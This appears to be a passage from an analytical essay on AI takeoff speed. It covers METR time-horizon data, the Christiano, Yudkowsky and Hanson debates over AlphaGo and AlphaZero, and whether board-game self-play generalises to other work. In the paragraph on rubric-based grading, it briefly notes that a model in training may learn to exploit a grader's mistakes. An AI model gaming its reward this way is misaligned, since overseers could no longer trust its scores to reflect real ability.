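A change in the rate of progress can matter a great deal even without a ten-year jump. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's report that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% under even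 their most aggressive model. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

METR's other long series is the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos, was slightly above trend at a 50% success rate and on trend or slightly below at 80%. His estimate for Mythos at 50% was around 40 hours, which is beyond the 30 hours of the longest task in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times behind the series and found that the doubling time changed by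 less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

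## Whether fast learning at board games is a guide to general AI

The popular version of the argument is that AlphaZero became superhuman within hours, so an AGI might pass through the whole range of human ability just as quickly. But rapid improvement within one training run may be weak evidence of how abruptly AGI will arrive, and AlphaZero's improvement may have depended on features of board games that most other work lacks.

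### The training run and the previous system

Paul Christiano made the first objection in February 2018. He wrote that machine-learning systems typically go from "really lame" to "really awesome" over days of training, so the training curve seems almost irrelevant to how abruptly AGI will arrive. He would instead compare a new AGI with the one its makers could have trained six months earlier. If the older system was nearly as good, people have had six months to get used to something like the new one, however quickly the new one learned.

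DeepMind's Go programs show how much the two comparisons can differ. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four of them on a single Elo scale in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain | Expected score against the program before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
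| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days' training | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It has no rating on this scale, but it was only about 70 points stronger than the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero began its 40-day run with random moves and passed every human player on the way up. Yet it finished only 327 points above a program that DeepMind already had nine months earlier. So far this supports Christiano. But the whole series gained 2,041 points in two years, or about 510 every six months, and a lead of 510 points means winning about 95% of the games. A six-month-old Go program was therefore a poor substitute for the latest one. Christiano's comparison is the right one to make, but it does not always give a reassuring answer. (The ratings come from DeepMind's internal tournament, and both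 Christiano and Yudkowsky later expressed doubts about Elo differences so far above human level.)

Nate Soares of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, made a reply of this kind. He wrote that DeepMind had taken AlphaGo Lee's design apart and rebuilt it, rather than just training it a bit more, and that the new design learned much faster. Nobody, he added, was saying that AlphaZero's learning curve had massive discontinuities. He expected some future systems to overtake all human knowledge in an afternoon for the same reason. Grace answered that a steep learning curve would matter only if it made the new system much better than previous ones. It remains in dispute how often a new design will perform far better than the old ones.

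A design that adds few new ideas to its predecessor can also perform much better. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of an AI with all 20. In his view, AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. The same page raises the questions of whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind and how good its second-best attempt was. If DeepMind had a series of slightly weaker prototypes, the public jump partly reflects when it chose to announce its results.

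Short training runs could also be dangerous without any jump over earlier systems, because they leave overseers little time. Suppose a system trains for 100 days and goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a single day. Overseers who test it once a week have a one-in-seven chance of testing it on that day. This is a good reason to test systems often during training, but a weaker reason to expect a surprise, since overseers would already have seen what was coming from an almost equally capable predecessor.

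### The exchange of 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021. Christiano said that Yudkowsky was significantly overestimating how far AlphaZero had departed from the trend. He argued that a leap like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that even then it amounts to only a few years of progress. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, where big, easy improvements would be hard to find.

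Yudkowsky thought that AGI could come from a strange prototype whose predecessors had never been useful enough to attract that much money. His analogy was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission sets off *k* others on average. After *n* generations, the reaction has changed in size by a factor of *k*ⁿ:

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/22,000

1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

A tiny improvement in the reactor thus turns a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. Yudkowsky granted that a mediocre self-improving AI would come before a great one, but saw no reason for the gap to be years rather than a month or even an hour.

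Christiano replied that if some system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first. He also made a prediction that could be tested sooner, that coding assistants would start out poor, improve slightly, and greatly speed up programming before anything more drastic happened. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two years. METR's time horizons for software tasks have since lengthened from one model to the next, roughly as Christiano expected. But gradual progress before a threshold does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was mainly about what happens after it.

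Christiano still gave an abrupt arrival of general AI a probability of about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His objection removes AlphaZero's four-hour climb as evidence for an abrupt arrival, but it doesn't affect other arguments for one.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, and much less on a system's overall design, or "architecture".

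AlphaGo Zero looked like evidence against this. In his October 2017 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. DeepMind had also pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple program, whereas on Hanson's view a laboratory should need components from a market of suppliers. And in two years Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than humans, without improving their own designs.

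Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he thought the evidence still counted. He argued that if progress is supposed to be slow and specific to each domain even for AI with human-like generality, progress should not be so fast for AI without that generality. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it, so the result was more extreme than his own theory had led him to expect.

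Silver and colleagues' experiments on AlphaGo Zero help to separate these claims. Switching to a residual network, in which information can skip layers, added over 600 Elo. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and judge positions added around another 600. These results support Yudkowsky's view of the importance of architecture. But AlphaGo Master, which combined the same basic algorithm and architecture with human games and hand-designed features, had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points that separate AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Zero. So most of the improvement did not require DeepMind to discard human knowledge. Residual networks also came from image-recognition research at another company, which is the kind of borrowing Hanson expected.

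Self-play still worked better than learning from human examples. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting their moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. One more simple tool, he argued, is little evidence of how many tools general intelligence needs. For one team to foom, its new tool would have to be the last one required, and powerful enough to beat the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those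 in the whole economy.

Some readers thought Hanson was treating the evidence as worthless. He answered by comparing it to a large terrorist attack, which is evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. Each day without an attack is weak evidence that they are not, so the estimate may end up unchanged over the whole period. This is a fair reply about the number of big discoveries, but it does not fully answer one reader's point that AlphaGo Zero had improved on a complicated system by removing parts. If that kept happening in broader and broader domains, the number of tools needed would fall.

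To win the argument, Yudkowsky would have to show that a few simple methods cover most of the work people do, and that one laboratory could find them long before its rivals. He would also have to show that an AI could quickly acquire the facts about the world that it could not work out by thinking alone. He recognised this last difficulty but doubted that it would hold AI back for long. Hanson would have to show that broad ability needs many separate parts that no single learning method can replace. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

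Language models have considerable breadth, since the same basic kind of network, trained on text, can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. By 2021 Yudkowsky considered Hanson's position refuted, partly because of GPT-3. But these models got their breadth by learning from what people had written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Several rival companies also build models of comparable ability, so the record so far is closer to Hanson's view on whether one laboratory would pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

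Yudkowsky's point about simplicity applies even better to AlphaZero than to AlphaGo Zero. As Silver and colleagues explain, AlphaGo Zero exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, but AlphaZero dropped this because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. The point about human knowledge also applies, since AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game.

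The point about one laboratory's lead applies less well to general AI. AlphaZero was at most about a year ahead of the trend in chess, and others soon reproduced the method. Jane Street's *Accelerating self play learning in Go* describes KataGo, a program that one of the firm's researchers started outside work, motivated by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. KataGo became stronger than Facebook's self-taught program, ELF OpenGo, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, whereas AlphaZero had used thousands of TPUs. Techniques specific to Go accounted for some of this reduction in computing, so human knowledge of the game was still useful for making learning more efficient.

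### What AlphaZero was given

AI Impacts mentions a bolder reason to take Go seriously, which is that the mental moves it requires may be basically all that a large class of intellectual activities needs. One would then only have to add a way of finding one's way around many different contexts. That addition may be most of the problem, because board games provided AlphaZero with several things that other activities do not:

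- It had the exact rules, so its search could work out precisely which position would follow from any series of moves.
- Its practice games were real games. A robot that trains in a simulator has to cope later with whatever the simulator got wrong, but chess on a chip is the same game as chess on a board.
- It could see the whole position. In poker or a business negotiation, the best move also depends on what other people know and are hiding.
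- Every game ended with a clear result, so no person had to judge whether a move was good.
- It could practise almost without limit, and losing cost nothing. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess.

Later systems did not need some of these. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions in its search instead of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set records on Atari video games. But it still trained on the real games, which supplied the results and as much practice as it needed. EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, needed much less practice. It did better than a human tester on the typical Atari game after about two hours of play.

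Reinforcement learning has also been applied to language models, a setting further from board games. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote out many attempts at each problem, a simple program checked the final answers, and training made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This training needed no opponent or simulator of the world, but it did need a clear result for every attempt. Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero started from a network that had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

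### Work without an automatic check

Much valuable work has no quick check like the result of a board game. Nobody can score a company's strategy or a new law within a second, and the eventual outcome depends on many other things. Slow results are a problem even where the outcome is clear. AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times in nine hours of chess training. If each update had to wait a day for a result, they would take more than 1,900 years. A better learner would learn more from each result and could run many trials at once, but faster chips would not make a clinical trial finish sooner.

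Training on checkable problems might still produce skills that are useful elsewhere. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 language models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other domains. However, the training method made a big difference. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. This is encouraging for the AlphaZero approach, although the tests in the other subjects also had scorable answers.

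Another approach is to create a way to check answers in fields that lack one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade a second model's answers to medical and scientific questions, using a list of criteria for each question, and trained the second model on those grades. This worked better than asking for a single overall grade. But the grading model can make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules determine the result of each game.

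Evidence from 2026 also suggests that models do better on tasks whose results can be checked than on other tasks. The leap in mathematics came in a field where a proof is either valid or not. But in Naam's comparison, extrapolated benchmark results far exceeded what models achieved in internal use at OpenAI and Google. Some of that difference may come from how the companies measured internal work, but it is too large for benchmark success to be a direct measure of success at a job.

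AI research may be an important exception. Researchers can often tell within hours whether a change to a training method has lowered a model's error, and they can repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows. If AI learns this work unusually quickly, it could help build systems that are better at everything else, including tasks with slow or unclear results. AlphaZero is more relevant to that possibility than to a direct leap in general ability. But we can't estimate from AlphaZero how much faster research would go, since large experiments need a lot of computing power and take time.

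According to AI Impacts, even a confirmed jump in board games would not suggest a jump in any other specific area. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) named protein folding, reducing energy consumption and the search for new materials as other possible uses of such techniques. Three years later, DeepMind made a leap in protein folding with AlphaFold 2. But that system learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out, and did not use self-play. The Go results alone gave no reason to expect a leap in protein folding rather than in energy or materials.
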